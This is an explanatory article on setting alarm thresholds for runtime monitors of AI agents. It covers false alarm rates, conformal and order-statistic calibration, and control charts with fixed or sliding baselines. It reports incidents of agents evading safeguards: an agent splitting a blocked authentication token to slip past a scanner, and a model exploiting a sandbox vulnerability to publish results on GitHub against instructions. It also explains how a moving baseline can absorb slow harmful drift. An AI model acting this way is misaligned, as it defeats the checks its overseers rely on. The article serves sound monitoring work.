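# Controlling false alarms when monitoring AI agents under constant distribution shift

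## What a runtime monitor does and how its false alarms are counted

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, searching the web or sending messages. It uses the result of each action to choose the next. A runtime monitor is separate software that checks those actions while the agent is in use and raises an alarm when something seems to be going wrong. Companies use monitors because agents take far more actions than people can review.

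A false alarm is an alarm about an agent that was doing nothing wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a trade-off in deciding when to alarm, because false alarms reduce users' trust and the agent's autonomy, while missed detections let harmful actions go ahead. Too many interruptions can also make people worse at catching real danger. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that repeatedly asked for permission, including once for a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused that command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

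Engineers have long dealt with false alarms in factories and computer networks. AI agents make this harder because their normal behaviour keeps changing, so an alarm threshold that suited last month's work may work poorly for this month's.

### From an action to an alarm

A run, which many papers call a trajectory, is one complete attempt by an agent at a task. It consists of steps. Each step is an action and its result.

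Suppose a user asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches" in a repository. The agent lists the branches on the shared server and issues a command to delete those that match a pattern, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks any action that could do real damage before it runs. A fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision, and a slower model that can reason re-examines whatever the filter flags. In this example, the classifier blocks the deletion and returns the reason to the agent, which can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the software stops the agent and asks the user to step in. If no user is present, it ends the process.

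Other monitors act later. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one that reviews the whole run so far, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something nobody would approve. In one incident, a scanner blocked an agent for using an authentication token, so the agent split the token into two fragments and reassembled it while the program ran. OpenAI's monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who lets the work continue if the alarm was false. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI also has a system that reviews its internal coding agents' interactions within 30 minutes of completion, assigns each a severity and alerts a team.

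In all these designs, the monitor gives a step or a run a monitor score, a number meant to rise with the chance of harm or failure, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. A classifier that answers yes or no has its threshold built in. If the monitor scores every step, a run triggers an alarm exactly when its highest score crosses the threshold, so the highest score is the one to calibrate.

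To call an alarm false, we need a definition of "nothing is wrong". Statisticians call that definition the null hypothesis, and an alarm rejects it. In *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025), the null hypothesis is that a single run's sequence of scores comes from the distribution that successful runs produce. A safety team would replace "successful" with "harmless". The monitor's power is the probability that a run that is actually harmful or failing triggers an alarm.

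To choose a threshold, a team needs a calibration set, meaning past runs that someone has labelled harmless or harmful. Say it holds 999 harmless runs, and nine of them have a highest score at least as large as that of a new run. The p-value of the new run is then

$$p = \frac{1 + 9}{1 + 999} = 0.01.$$

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed when the null hypothesis is true. If the new run is harmless and resembles the old ones, its rank among the 1,000 is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000 (ignoring ties), so it lands in the top ten 1% of the time. A rule that alarms whenever p is at most 0.01 therefore has a 1% chance of alarming on such a run.

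That argument depends on new runs resembling the old ones. Formally, the runs must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling past and future runs together would not change their joint distribution. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, considers this hard to justify for deployed systems, because users adapt to earlier answers, retrieved documents change, tool results feed into later prompts, and developers update the model.

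### Why agents keep shifting, and when it matters

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) defines a generative agent as a system whose behaviour can change with its context, tools, base model or environment. Operators routinely change all four. A new kind of task is enough to change which actions are common, how long runs last and how often they fail.

New tools can disrupt the monitor as well as the agent. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained detectors to spot agents that had followed instructions planted in the content they read. They then lowered the share of tool calls that used tools from the training data. The ranking of the detectors crossed over near 50% and reversed below that. One detector represented every unfamiliar tool by a single "unknown" input that its training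 had never adjusted. Its scores for runs full of new tools therefore rested partly on arbitrary numbers and could jump even when the agent was behaving well.

Stored memories can also change an agent's behaviour. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compares an agent's tool calls with no stored memories, with neutral ones and with biased ones. Biased memories made the tool calls markedly worse in every model tested, while neutral ones did little damage. Interacting with other agents can change behaviour as well. Helm and colleagues simulated five agents that questioned one another about 50 facts, ten of which changed over time. Agents had to drift to stay accurate on the changing facts. Those that never overwrote what they had learned soon fell to about 20% accuracy on these facts, which is chance level.

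A model update can introduce unwanted behavior. OpenAI reports that when its earlier models reached the limits of a sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain them), they stopped and returned to the user. A newer model built for long tasks often kept trying. After it was told to post its results only to Slack, it spent an hour finding a vulnerability in the sandbox and then published the results on GitHub.

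So a monitor that detects change will detect good and bad change alike. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, proposed to separate the two by their consequences. Let $R_0$ be the risk under the original conditions, for example the share of runs that do harm, and let $\varepsilon$ be the increase that the operator will tolerate. A shift is benign as long as the current risk $R$ satisfies

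$$R \le R_0 + \varepsilon,$$

and harmful once $R$ exceeds that limit. If one run in 10,000 did harm during calibration and the operator tolerates one more, the limit is two in 10,000. A new payment tool that doubles the length of every run but leaves the harm rate alone is a benign shift, however strange the runs look. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use the same dividing line, with the risk averaged over the whole time since deployment.

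$R$ depends on labels, which are scarce. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) describes monitoring pipelines in which nobody ever finds out which alarms were right. Such a pipeline must rely on the scores alone, and benign shifts also change the scores.

### Four ways to count false alarms

A team that wants "few false alarms" could mean at least four things. A hypothetical example shows how much these meanings differ. Suppose a fleet of agents completes 1,000 harmless runs a day, each 20 steps long. The monitor has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm at each step, independently of the other steps, and it also raises one true alarm a day.

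| Measure | Definition | In the invented fleet |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per step | Probability that a harmless step triggers an alarm | 0.1% |
| False alarm rate | Probability that a harmless run triggers at least one alarm | 2.0% |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | Expected share of alarms that are false, counted as zero when there are no alarms | about 95% |
| Average time between false alarms | Expected wait for a false alarm while nothing is wrong | about 73 minutes |

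All four numbers describe the same monitor on the same day. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 0.1% even though 19 out of 20 alarms the analyst saw were false.

The gap between steps and runs is plain arithmetic. If each of $n$ independent steps has false alarm probability $p$, the chance of at least one false alarm in the run is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates that a 5% false alarm rate per step gives a 22.6% chance of at least one false alarm over 5 steps, 40.1% over 10 steps, and 64.2% over 20 steps. A team that wants a 5% false alarm rate on 20-step runs has to hold the rate per step to about 0.26%.

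Steps in a real run are rarely independent. A classifier that misreads one harmless command will probably misread the next one like it, so false alarms bunch together in fewer runs. Gao notes that without any assumption about dependence, the rate per run can be anywhere from $p$ to $np$ (or to 100%, if $np$ is larger). The unit also matters. If an agent retries a task ten times and the operator pays for review by the task, all ten attempts belong in one count, and collecting more data on single steps does not fix a wrong choice of unit.

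Whether to count false alarms per step or per run should depend on what happens after an alarm, as Claude Code's classifier illustrates. Anthropic measured false positives on 0.4% of tool calls, which would mean a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block over 100 independent calls. If every block ended the session, the product would be nearly unusable for long jobs. But the agent usually needs only one retry after a block, so the rate per step is a close measure of the disruption. Where an alarm stops the run or summons a person, the rate per run is the one to limit. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included at least one block, though presumably some of those blocks were correct.

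The chance of a false alarm also compounds over calendar time. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) considers someone who checks a deployed model once a day and raises an alarm whenever p is below 0.05. Over a year, a false alarm is almost certain even if the model never changes. If the checks are independent, the expected wait for one is 20 days. Statisticians call this wait the average run length, where "run" means a stretch of time, not an agent's attempt at a task. A guarantee on the average run length allows for an eventual false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas set a stricter requirement for their basic test, which must keep the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm below a chosen limit, however long monitoring continues.

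Average waits add up across a fleet. When each stream of data has its own detector, as *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains, limits on the individual waits roughly control how many false alarms arrive in total over a given period. A thousand agents that each produce one false alarm every thousand days give their operators about one a day. That figure says nothing about how many of the day's alarms are worth reading, which is what the false discovery rate measures. With $V$ false alarms among $R$ alarms in total (here $R$ counts alarms, and no longer stands for risk),

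$$\mathrm{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R, 1)}\right].$$

*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) compares this with a stricter measure, the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of even one false detection. If a fleet completes a million runs, keeping that probability small would mean the monitor almost never raises an alarm.

### What happens when harm is rare

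The false discovery rate is the only one of the four measures that depends on how common harm is. Suppose a monitor with 80% power and a 1% false alarm rate checks 1,000,000 runs, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 80 of the harmful runs and raises false alarms on 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 0.8% of the 10,079 alarms are true, so a reviewer opens about 126 cases for each true alarm.

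Greater power would hardly help. A monitor that caught all 100 harmful runs at the same false alarm rate would still be wrong in 99% of its alarms. The false alarm rate has to fall, and by a great deal: for half the alarms to be true at 80% power, it would have to be about 0.008%, or one harmless run in 12,500. The general formula for precision, the share of alarms that are true, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{power}}{\pi \cdot \text{power} + (1 - \pi) \cdot \text{false alarm rate}},$$

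where $\pi$ is the share of runs that are harmful.

Published tests of agent monitors tend to hide this effect because bad runs make up a large share of their test sets. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, 16% to 86% of the samples were attacks or anomalies. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless run 87.9% of the time. When attacks made up 2% of sessions, its precision was 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. Precision also ranged from 0.039 to 0.117 depending on how many of the harmless runs resembled attacks.

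*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports the same sharp drop in precision for ordinary failures. Its detector had a precision of at least 0.97 on a test set in which 87% of runs failed. At a 10% false alarm rate, it caught 63% of failures. Those rates give a precision of 0.25 if one run in twenty fails and 0.06 if one in a hundred does.

For this reason, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) bases the permitted false alarm rate on the number of cases reviewers can read, then sets the threshold from that rate. It cites an earlier set-up in which people could review 2% of runs. The 10,079 alarms in the example above would fit within that limit, though reviewers would spend nearly all of their time on harmless runs.

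### Four ways to decide when to alarm

Researchers disagree about how to control any of these error rates while the agent's behaviour shifts. Some would calibrate a fixed threshold once, on labelled past runs, and keep it until someone recalibrates. Others, including Helm and colleagues, would compare the agent with its own recent behaviour, so that gradual, legitimate change doesn't set off an alarm. A third group would accumulate evidence from step to step as e-values and raise an alarm only when the total is strong enough to remain valid however often anyone has checked it. A fourth approach treats monitoring as an endless series of tests that share one error budget. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) surveys this approach.

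## The case for one fixed, calibrated threshold

A fixed threshold is the simplest of the four ways to decide when to alarm. A team calculates one number from past runs, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever a score exceeds it. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, point out that this method adds almost no computation and needs no model beyond the one that produces the scores. In their experiments, it was competitive with more elaborate monitors. An auditor with the calibration scores can recompute the threshold in a spreadsheet. Calibration requires only harmless runs, which most teams have plenty of, though someone has to confirm that they were harmless.

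The best argument for a fixed threshold is that, if properly calibrated, it keeps the false alarm rate within a stated limit as long as future runs resemble past ones. Unlike common shortcuts, it guarantees this for any distribution of scores, even with a small calibration set.

### Cut-offs without calibration

Suppose a team has 30 harmless runs of a coding agent, each on a different task. The monitor scores every step from 0 to 1, and the team records the highest score in each run. The five largest of these are 0.91, 0.83, 0.78, 0.74 and 0.69, and all 30 have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The team will accept a false alarm rate of at most 10%.

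A traditional rule is to raise an alarm at three standard deviations above the mean. Here that threshold is 1.05, which no score can reach, so the monitor would never raise an alarm. The number of standard deviations doesn't determine the false alarm rate. If scores follow a bell curve, a harmless run exceeds the three-deviation mark 0.13% of the time, but for other distributions the figure can be anything from zero to 10%. Rules like this are still in use. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes a defence against poisoned agent memories that flags a stored record when its score falls a chosen number of standard deviations below the average. That number is a tuning parameter and isn't tied to an error rate.

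Another shortcut is to treat the monitor's output as a probability and use the desired false alarm rate as the threshold. Sadhuka and colleagues tried this with models that estimate, after each step, how likely a run is to succeed. They raised an alarm if the estimate ever fell below 0.4, a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 40%. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, the false alarm rate was 60%. The same kind of threshold stayed within its limit on a set of medical questions, but a user could not have known from the rule alone which result to expect.

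### Why calibrated probabilities don't help

Bad probabilities don't fully account for the 60%, because false alarms still exceeded the limit when Sadhuka and colleagues tested corrected scores. The correction, isotonic regression, fits a curve that never falls, so a higher raw score never maps to a lower probability. Ideally, 70% of the runs with a corrected score of 0.7 then succeed. Statisticians call such scores calibrated, which is different from calibrating a threshold.

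They explain why with a small example, restated here in whole numbers. Suppose a perfectly calibrated monitor scores 100,000 runs. It gives 99,000 of them a 0.5% chance of success, and 495 of those succeed. It gives the other 1,000 a 50% chance, and 500 of those succeed. A team that wants a 1% false alarm rate raises an alarm whenever the chance of success is 1% or less. The monitor then flags 495 of the 995 successful runs, a false alarm rate of about 50%.

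The scores in this example are perfectly calibrated. But a calibrated score gives the chance that a run is good *given its score*, while the false alarm rate is the chance of a bad score *given that the run is good*. Converting one into the other requires knowing how common good runs are. The cut-off does limit the share of alarms that are false, called the false discovery rate. Here 495 of the 99,000 alarms were false, or 0.5%, which might satisfy someone who cares about that rate. This limit no longer holds when the monitor checks every step, because a good run gets a new chance to fall below the cut-off each time.

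### Calibrating on the worst moment of each run

The alternative is to use only the order of the scores and ignore what their values are supposed to mean. The team scores every step of its harmless runs, keeps the highest score from each run, and sorts these from lowest to highest. (Schirmer and colleagues keep the lowest, because low scores mean unsafe in their work.) Limiting how often the highest score of a new harmless run exceeds the threshold then limits the false alarm rate per run, regardless of how long the run is or how closely its steps depend on one another.

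The calibration runs must not have been used to train the monitor. A monitor tends to fit its training runs unusually well, so a threshold based on them will probably be too low for new runs. *Dream2Discern* (2026), which presents a system for predicting failures in teams of agents, sets its threshold using training runs and therefore calls its 5% setting nominal rather than guaranteed.

A threshold that 10% of the calibration runs exceed can have a true false-alarm rate above 10%, because it is fitted to one sample. In the example, this threshold is 0.74, since three of the 30 runs scored higher. The detector in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* sets its threshold this way. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets and set a 5% threshold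 on each by the same method. The true error rate was above 5% in about half of them. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several splits of the data, did no better.

### A guarantee on average

Conformal risk control corrects the obvious rule by adding one imaginary false alarm. In the general version, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, each calibration example has a loss that never rises as the threshold $\lambda$ rises and never exceeds a bound $B$. If $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ is the average loss over $n$ calibration examples and $\alpha$ is the limit, the method picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which

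$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

For false alarms, the loss is 1 if a harmless run's highest score exceeds $\lambda$ and 0 otherwise, so $B = 1$. Let $A(\lambda)$ be the number of calibration runs that exceed $\lambda$. The condition becomes

$$\frac{A(\lambda) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha.$$

In the example, a threshold of 0.74 gives $(3+1)/31 = 12.9\%$, which is too high. A threshold of 0.78 gives $(2+1)/31 = 9.7\%$, so the team uses 0.78. The team can also find this threshold directly by taking the $k$-th lowest score, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up. Here $k = \lceil 27.9 \rceil = 28$.

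To prove this, suppose the team could include the new run when choosing its threshold. At most 10% of the resulting 31 runs would exceed that threshold. The new run is equally likely to hold any place in the ranking, so its chance of exceeding the threshold is at most 10%. The team can't include the new run, so it assumes the worst, that the run would be a false alarm. That assumption can only raise the threshold, and a higher threshold never causes more false alarms.

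The last step requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. A loss that combines false alarms and missed harmful runs may not, because raising the threshold reduces one and increases the other. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this property, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee when a team chooses among $m$ preset thresholds: the loss can exceed the limit only by an amount on the order of $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$. The problem does not arise when a team limits false alarms alone. A team can also use the same method to limit missed detections, calibrating on harmful runs, but then the method does not limit the false alarm rate.

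The weakness of conformal risk control is that the 10% limit holds only on average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn, and the team has drawn only one. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, applied this rule to real agent runs with a limit of 10%. On τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, they calibrated with 718 successful runs. They trained separate monitors to warn of failure at six distances ahead, and the monitors' average false alarm rates on new runs ranged from 10.8% to 13.1%. All six used the same calibration runs, so one unlucky draw could have raised all the rates. Results like these don't contradict the guarantee, but they might surprise a customer who had been promised 10%.

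### A guarantee for almost every calibration set

A stricter approach also limits the chance that an unlucky calibration set leads to too many false alarms. The team picks a small probability $\delta$, such as 5%, and requires that the true false alarm rate exceed $\alpha$ for at most a fraction $\delta$ of possible calibration sets.

Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, do this with an upper confidence bound. For each threshold they compute a number $U(\lambda)$ that the true error rate exceeds with probability at most $\delta$. They then choose the smallest threshold at which $U$ is below $\alpha$ and stays below it for every higher threshold. The simplest such bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, is

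$$U(\lambda) = \frac{A(\lambda)}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The team can compute a bound for each threshold separately and then choose among thresholds using the same data, because the error rate only falls as the threshold rises. They could end up below the threshold where the true rate is exactly $\alpha$ only if the bound at that threshold were also below $\alpha$. That bound would be wrong, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

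Hoeffding's bound needs more runs than necessary, though. With 30 runs and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root alone is 22%, so no threshold qualifies, and a 10% limit would take 150 runs even if none of them exceeded the threshold. Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial calculation for yes-or-no losses like this one, where a run either triggers an alarm or doesn't.

That calculation leads to the order-statistic rule of Tong and colleagues, which Sadhuka and colleagues apply to the most suspicious score in each agent run. Let $q$ be the score that a harmless run exceeds with probability $\alpha$. A threshold is too low only if it lies below $q$. If the team uses the $k$-th lowest of its $n$ scores, this happens only when at most $n-k$ of the runs scored above $q$. Each run does so with probability $\alpha$, so the chance of a threshold that is too low is

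$$v(k) = \sum_{i=0}^{n-k} \binom{n}{i}\, \alpha^{i}\, (1-\alpha)^{n-i}.$$

The team takes the smallest $k$ for which $v(k) \le \delta$. In the example, $v(29) = 18\%$ and $v(30) = 0.9^{30} = 4.2\%$, so only the highest score, 0.91, can serve as the threshold. If scores can tie, as they often do when a language model produces round numbers, the formula gives an upper limit, provided that the monitor alarms only on scores above the threshold and not on scores equal to it.

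| Rule | Alarm above | Average false alarm rate | Chance that the true rate is over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 10% of calibration runs | 0.74 | 12.9% | 65% |
| Conformal risk control | 0.78 | 9.7% | 41% |
| Order statistic, δ = 0.05 | 0.91 | 3.2% | 4.2% |

The extra confidence requires a higher threshold, which catches fewer harmful runs. A harmful run that peaks at 0.85 triggers an alarm under conformal risk control but not under the order-statistic rule. The difference shrinks with more data. In one of Gao's tests, with 372 harmless requests for calibration and a 5% limit, the order-statistic rule chose the twelfth-highest score, where conformal risk control would have chosen the eighteenth-highest. A team that recalibrates every week could reasonably choose the average guarantee, since good and bad calibration draws will tend to even out. A team that sets a threshold once and uses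 it for a year has more reason to choose the stricter guarantee.

### How many harmless runs a team needs

The highest calibration score is the most cautious threshold that the order-statistic rule can choose. Its chance of being too low is $v(n) = (1-\alpha)^n$, the probability that all $n$ runs scored below $q$. Setting this to at most $\delta$ and taking logarithms gives

$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

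For $\alpha = \delta = 0.05$ the right-hand side is 58.4, so the team needs 59 harmless runs. Conformal risk control needs fewer, because its condition can be met once $1/(n+1) \le \alpha$.

| Limit on false alarm rate | Conformal risk control | Order statistic, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

These are the smallest sets that yield any threshold, and a threshold at the top of the list may catch very little. Most teams can collect a few hundred runs, but strict limits require many more. In the earlier example, where one run in 10,000 was harmful, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.008% for half the alarms to be true. Certifying that rate with 95% confidence takes about 37,400 harmless runs.

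With too few runs, the rule sets the threshold to infinity and the monitor never raises an alarm, which can look like success. Gao tried to calibrate a monitor for web agents on 23 harmless task templates, but even a 10% limit requires 29. The resulting monitor had no false alarms because it could not raise any alarms, and Gao reports this result as an abstention.

### Ten attempts at one task are not ten samples

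Gao counted templates instead of runs because the binomial formula assumes independent draws. Suppose a team collects 60 harmless runs by having its agent attempt each of six tasks ten times, then sets the threshold at the highest score across all 60. If the runs were independent, the probability that this threshold flags more than 5% of harmless runs would be $0.95^{60}$, or 4.6%. But attempts at the same task often look alike. In the extreme case where all ten attempts at each task have the same highest score, the team effectively has six samples, and the probability is $0.95^6$, or 74%.

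If the operator pays for review by the task, the remedy is to keep only the highest score among each task's harmless attempts. If each run counts separately, the team can pick one attempt per task at random. Either way, the team has far fewer samples than runs. SkillsBench, another benchmark that Huang and colleagues used, has 10,951 runs but only 89 tasks. They split the runs so that every task in the calibration and test sets also appears in the training set. This is a fair test of new attempts at familiar tasks, but it can't establish the false alarm rate on a new task.

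### What the guarantee rests on

All of this assumes that harmless runs in deployment come from the same distribution as the harmless runs in the calibration set. Conformal risk control requires the calibration and deployment runs to be exchangeable. Gao notes that the stricter guarantee also requires them to be independent draws from one distribution.

The assumption concerns only harmless runs. A wave of attacks doesn't invalidate the threshold, because the calculation doesn't use the share of harmful runs. If a few high-scoring harmful runs are mislabelled as harmless and end up in the calibration set, they raise the threshold, which leads to more missed detections but not more false alarms.

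The guarantee also does not depend on a good monitor. Random scores would satisfy a 5% limit on false alarms while catching only about 5% of harmful runs. Schirmer and colleagues therefore list the quality of the score as a main limitation. Another they list is that using one threshold for every step ignores any tendency of scores to rise or fall during a run.

The limit also applies to the whole mix of runs, not to each kind of work. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether agents obey instructions planted by attackers, one of Gao's monitors had a false alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack. Both rates come from just two false alarms, both on Slack tasks. Even so, a team whose agents took on a larger share of Slack work could see its false alarm rate rise even if no individual task changed.

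Another of Gao's AgentDojo monitors exceeded its false alarm limit when the assumption that calibration and test cases share a distribution failed. Its threshold was set on 100 calibration cases, with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate would be below 10%. On new tasks, it raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. If the assumption had held, the probability of a rate that high would have been about 0.2%.

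## The case for a baseline that moves with the agent

A fixed threshold limits false alarms only while harmless runs still resemble those in the calibration set, and this may soon stop being true of agents that learn, gain tools or take on new work. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) measured the effect on a monitor for classifiers that score text for harm. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a frozen reference sample. On the mixed traffic typical of a live product, false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on representative traffic.

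Supporters of a moving baseline argue that the monitor should keep re-estimating normal behavior from recent data. It then compares an agent's behavior with its own last few hundred steps or runs, instead of with a calibration set from months ago. There is some evidence that this also speeds up detection. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites work by Shukla in which monitors with adaptive baselines detected goal drift, safety violations, trust shocks and cost spikes faster than those with static thresholds.

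### Control charts

The method comes from factories, where engineers have used control charts since Walter Shewhart invented them in the 1920s. An engineer measures one quantity repeatedly, such as the width of a part, and plots it over time. The chart has a centre line at the mean $\hat\mu$ of some reference data and two control limits at

$$\hat\mu \pm k\hat\sigma,$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reference data and $k$ is usually 3. A point outside the limits raises an alarm.

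If the measurements follow a bell curve, 0.27% of points (one in 370) fall outside the limits when nothing is wrong. The rate can be higher for skewed data. NIST's *What are Control Charts?* gives the example of a count that averages 0.8 and crosses the upper limit 0.9% of the time, instead of the intended rate of about 0.1%. Agents produce many counts like this, such as the number of failed tool calls in a run.

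The reference data can come from a fixed window or a sliding window. A fixed window covers an initial period, and the limits calculated from it never change. A sliding window covers the $w$ most recent points, so the limits move with every new observation.

Short windows follow change quickly, but they estimate the mean and standard deviation poorly. Helm and colleagues give the exact cost for independent measurements that follow a bell curve. The probability of a false alarm at each point is

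$$P\left(|t_{w-1}| > k\sqrt{\frac{w}{w+1}}\right),$$

where $t_{w-1}$ follows Student's t-distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails. For $k = 3$, this gives about 0.3% with a window of 200 points and about 0.9% with a window of 20. A team that shortens its window to keep up with a fast-changing agent can therefore triple its false alarms before the agent does anything unusual.

### Adding up small deviations

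A Shewhart chart judges each point separately, so it can miss a small change that lasts. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds the deviations together. Let $y_t$ be the number of standard deviations by which the current value exceeds the reference mean. The chart tracks

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + y_t - a)$$

and raises an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. A second sum does the same for downward changes. The allowance $a$ is the deviation that the chart forgives at each step, and engineers usually set it to half the size of the change they want to catch. With $a = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, a lasting shift of one standard deviation adds 0.5 per step on average, so the sum reaches the limit after about ten steps.

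The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* illustrates this with seven random values that average about 50, followed by eight from a distribution with a mean of about 56.5. The standard deviation is 5 throughout. None of the 15 values crosses the three-sigma limits of 35 and 65, but the CUSUM raises an alarm at the fifth value after the change. The chapter also calculates the average wait for an alarm from each chart:

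| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart, k = 3 | CUSUM, a = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 steps | 465 steps |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects small shifts much faster and large ones slightly more slowly, so engineers often run both charts together. These figures apply when the engineer knows the true mean and standard deviation. In practice the estimated standard deviation is too low about half the time, which makes the limits too narrow and false alarms more frequent.

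For an agent that learns, though, sensitivity to small lasting changes can be a drawback. A CUSUM with a fixed reference adds up the small effects of legitimate learning just as it does those of a fault.

### Five agents that had to learn

Helm and colleagues compared fixed and sliding limits on the five question-answering agents introduced earlier. Each agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and began with its own share of the answers in a searchable memory. Ten of the facts could change, each with a 4% chance at every step. The simulation kept an agent's own share of these facts up to date, but the agent could learn about the others only by asking. At each step, an agent picked another at random, asked it five questions and stored the answers. Its memory favoured recent entries, so new answers could replace old ones.

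To draw a control chart, they had to reduce the behaviour of all five agents to a single number at each point in time. They did this in three stages:

1. They put the questions to every agent at each point in time. An embedding model, which converts text into a list of numbers, gave similar answers similar lists.
2. They measured how much the answers differed between every two combinations of agent and time. They then placed all these combinations on a line so that the distances along it matched the differences as closely as possible.
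3. They compared the positions of the five agents at each time with their positions at every other time. Repeating the placement gave one number for each time, and times with similar numbers were times when the group gave similar answers.

With limits calculated from steps 100 to 300, the number drifted below the centre line and repeatedly crossed the lower limit. These were false alarms, because the agents were only keeping up with the changing facts. With limits calculated from the previous 200 steps, the number mostly stayed within them.

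The simulation makes a good case that fixed limits can fail for agents that learn, but it is a less convincing test of a working monitor. The comparison follows one simulated history, and the agents only answered questions. The placement on the line also used data from the whole simulation, including steps a live monitor would not have seen yet. Helm and colleagues say that online use would require fixing the coordinates against a reference period. That would freeze part of the baseline. The chart also can't show which agent changed.

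### How a lasting change becomes normal

A sliding window eventually contains only data from after a change. Helm and colleagues prove that if every value shifts by the same amount and stays there, the probability of an alarm returns to the ordinary false alarm level after $w$ steps. This happens because the chart measures only how far the current value is from its recent average, and once both have shifted, that distance is the same as before the change.

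A change may be detectable for much less time than the window covers. Suppose a monitor score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the window holds 200 values, and $k = 3$. The mean then jumps to 4. The first new value has an 84% chance of crossing the upper limit of 3. But the new values soon raise the window's average, and also its standard deviation, because the window now mixes two levels. After ten new values, the limit is about 4.2, which is above the new mean of 4. After 50, it is about 7. The chart will almost certainly have raised an alarm by then, but an operator who dismissed it would get few further warnings.

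A moving baseline can absorb gradual harmful drift in the same way, without the drift standing out from the recent past. A CUSUM with a sliding-window reference doesn't prevent this, because its inputs also return to normal once the window fills with new data. But its running sum retains evidence from when the change was entering the window, so Helm and colleagues suggest that running it beside a Shewhart chart may catch some drift that either would miss alone.

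Helm and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate learning and detect harmful drift by every possible adversary. Their theorems cover only the charts described here, showing that fixed limits raise false alarms when the agents learn and that sliding limits can miss slow harm. The proofs also assume that readings are independent and share one distribution while nothing is wrong, which they acknowledge was not true even in their simulation. The conjecture seems most plausible for monitors that receive only a stream of behaviour, where harmful and harmless changes can look identical. Monitoring the rate of harm would add information that a control chart lacks.

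Leong takes the opposite approach and freezes the reference throughout monitoring, arguing that the validity of the tests depends on a fixed reference. The reference then changes only when someone decides to recalibrate. A lasting change can't silently become normal, but the operator has to put up with false alarms until the next recalibration. Whoever recalibrates must also check that the agent's recent behaviour was harmless, because any harmful change in it will become part of the new reference.

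### Correcting the threshold after each error

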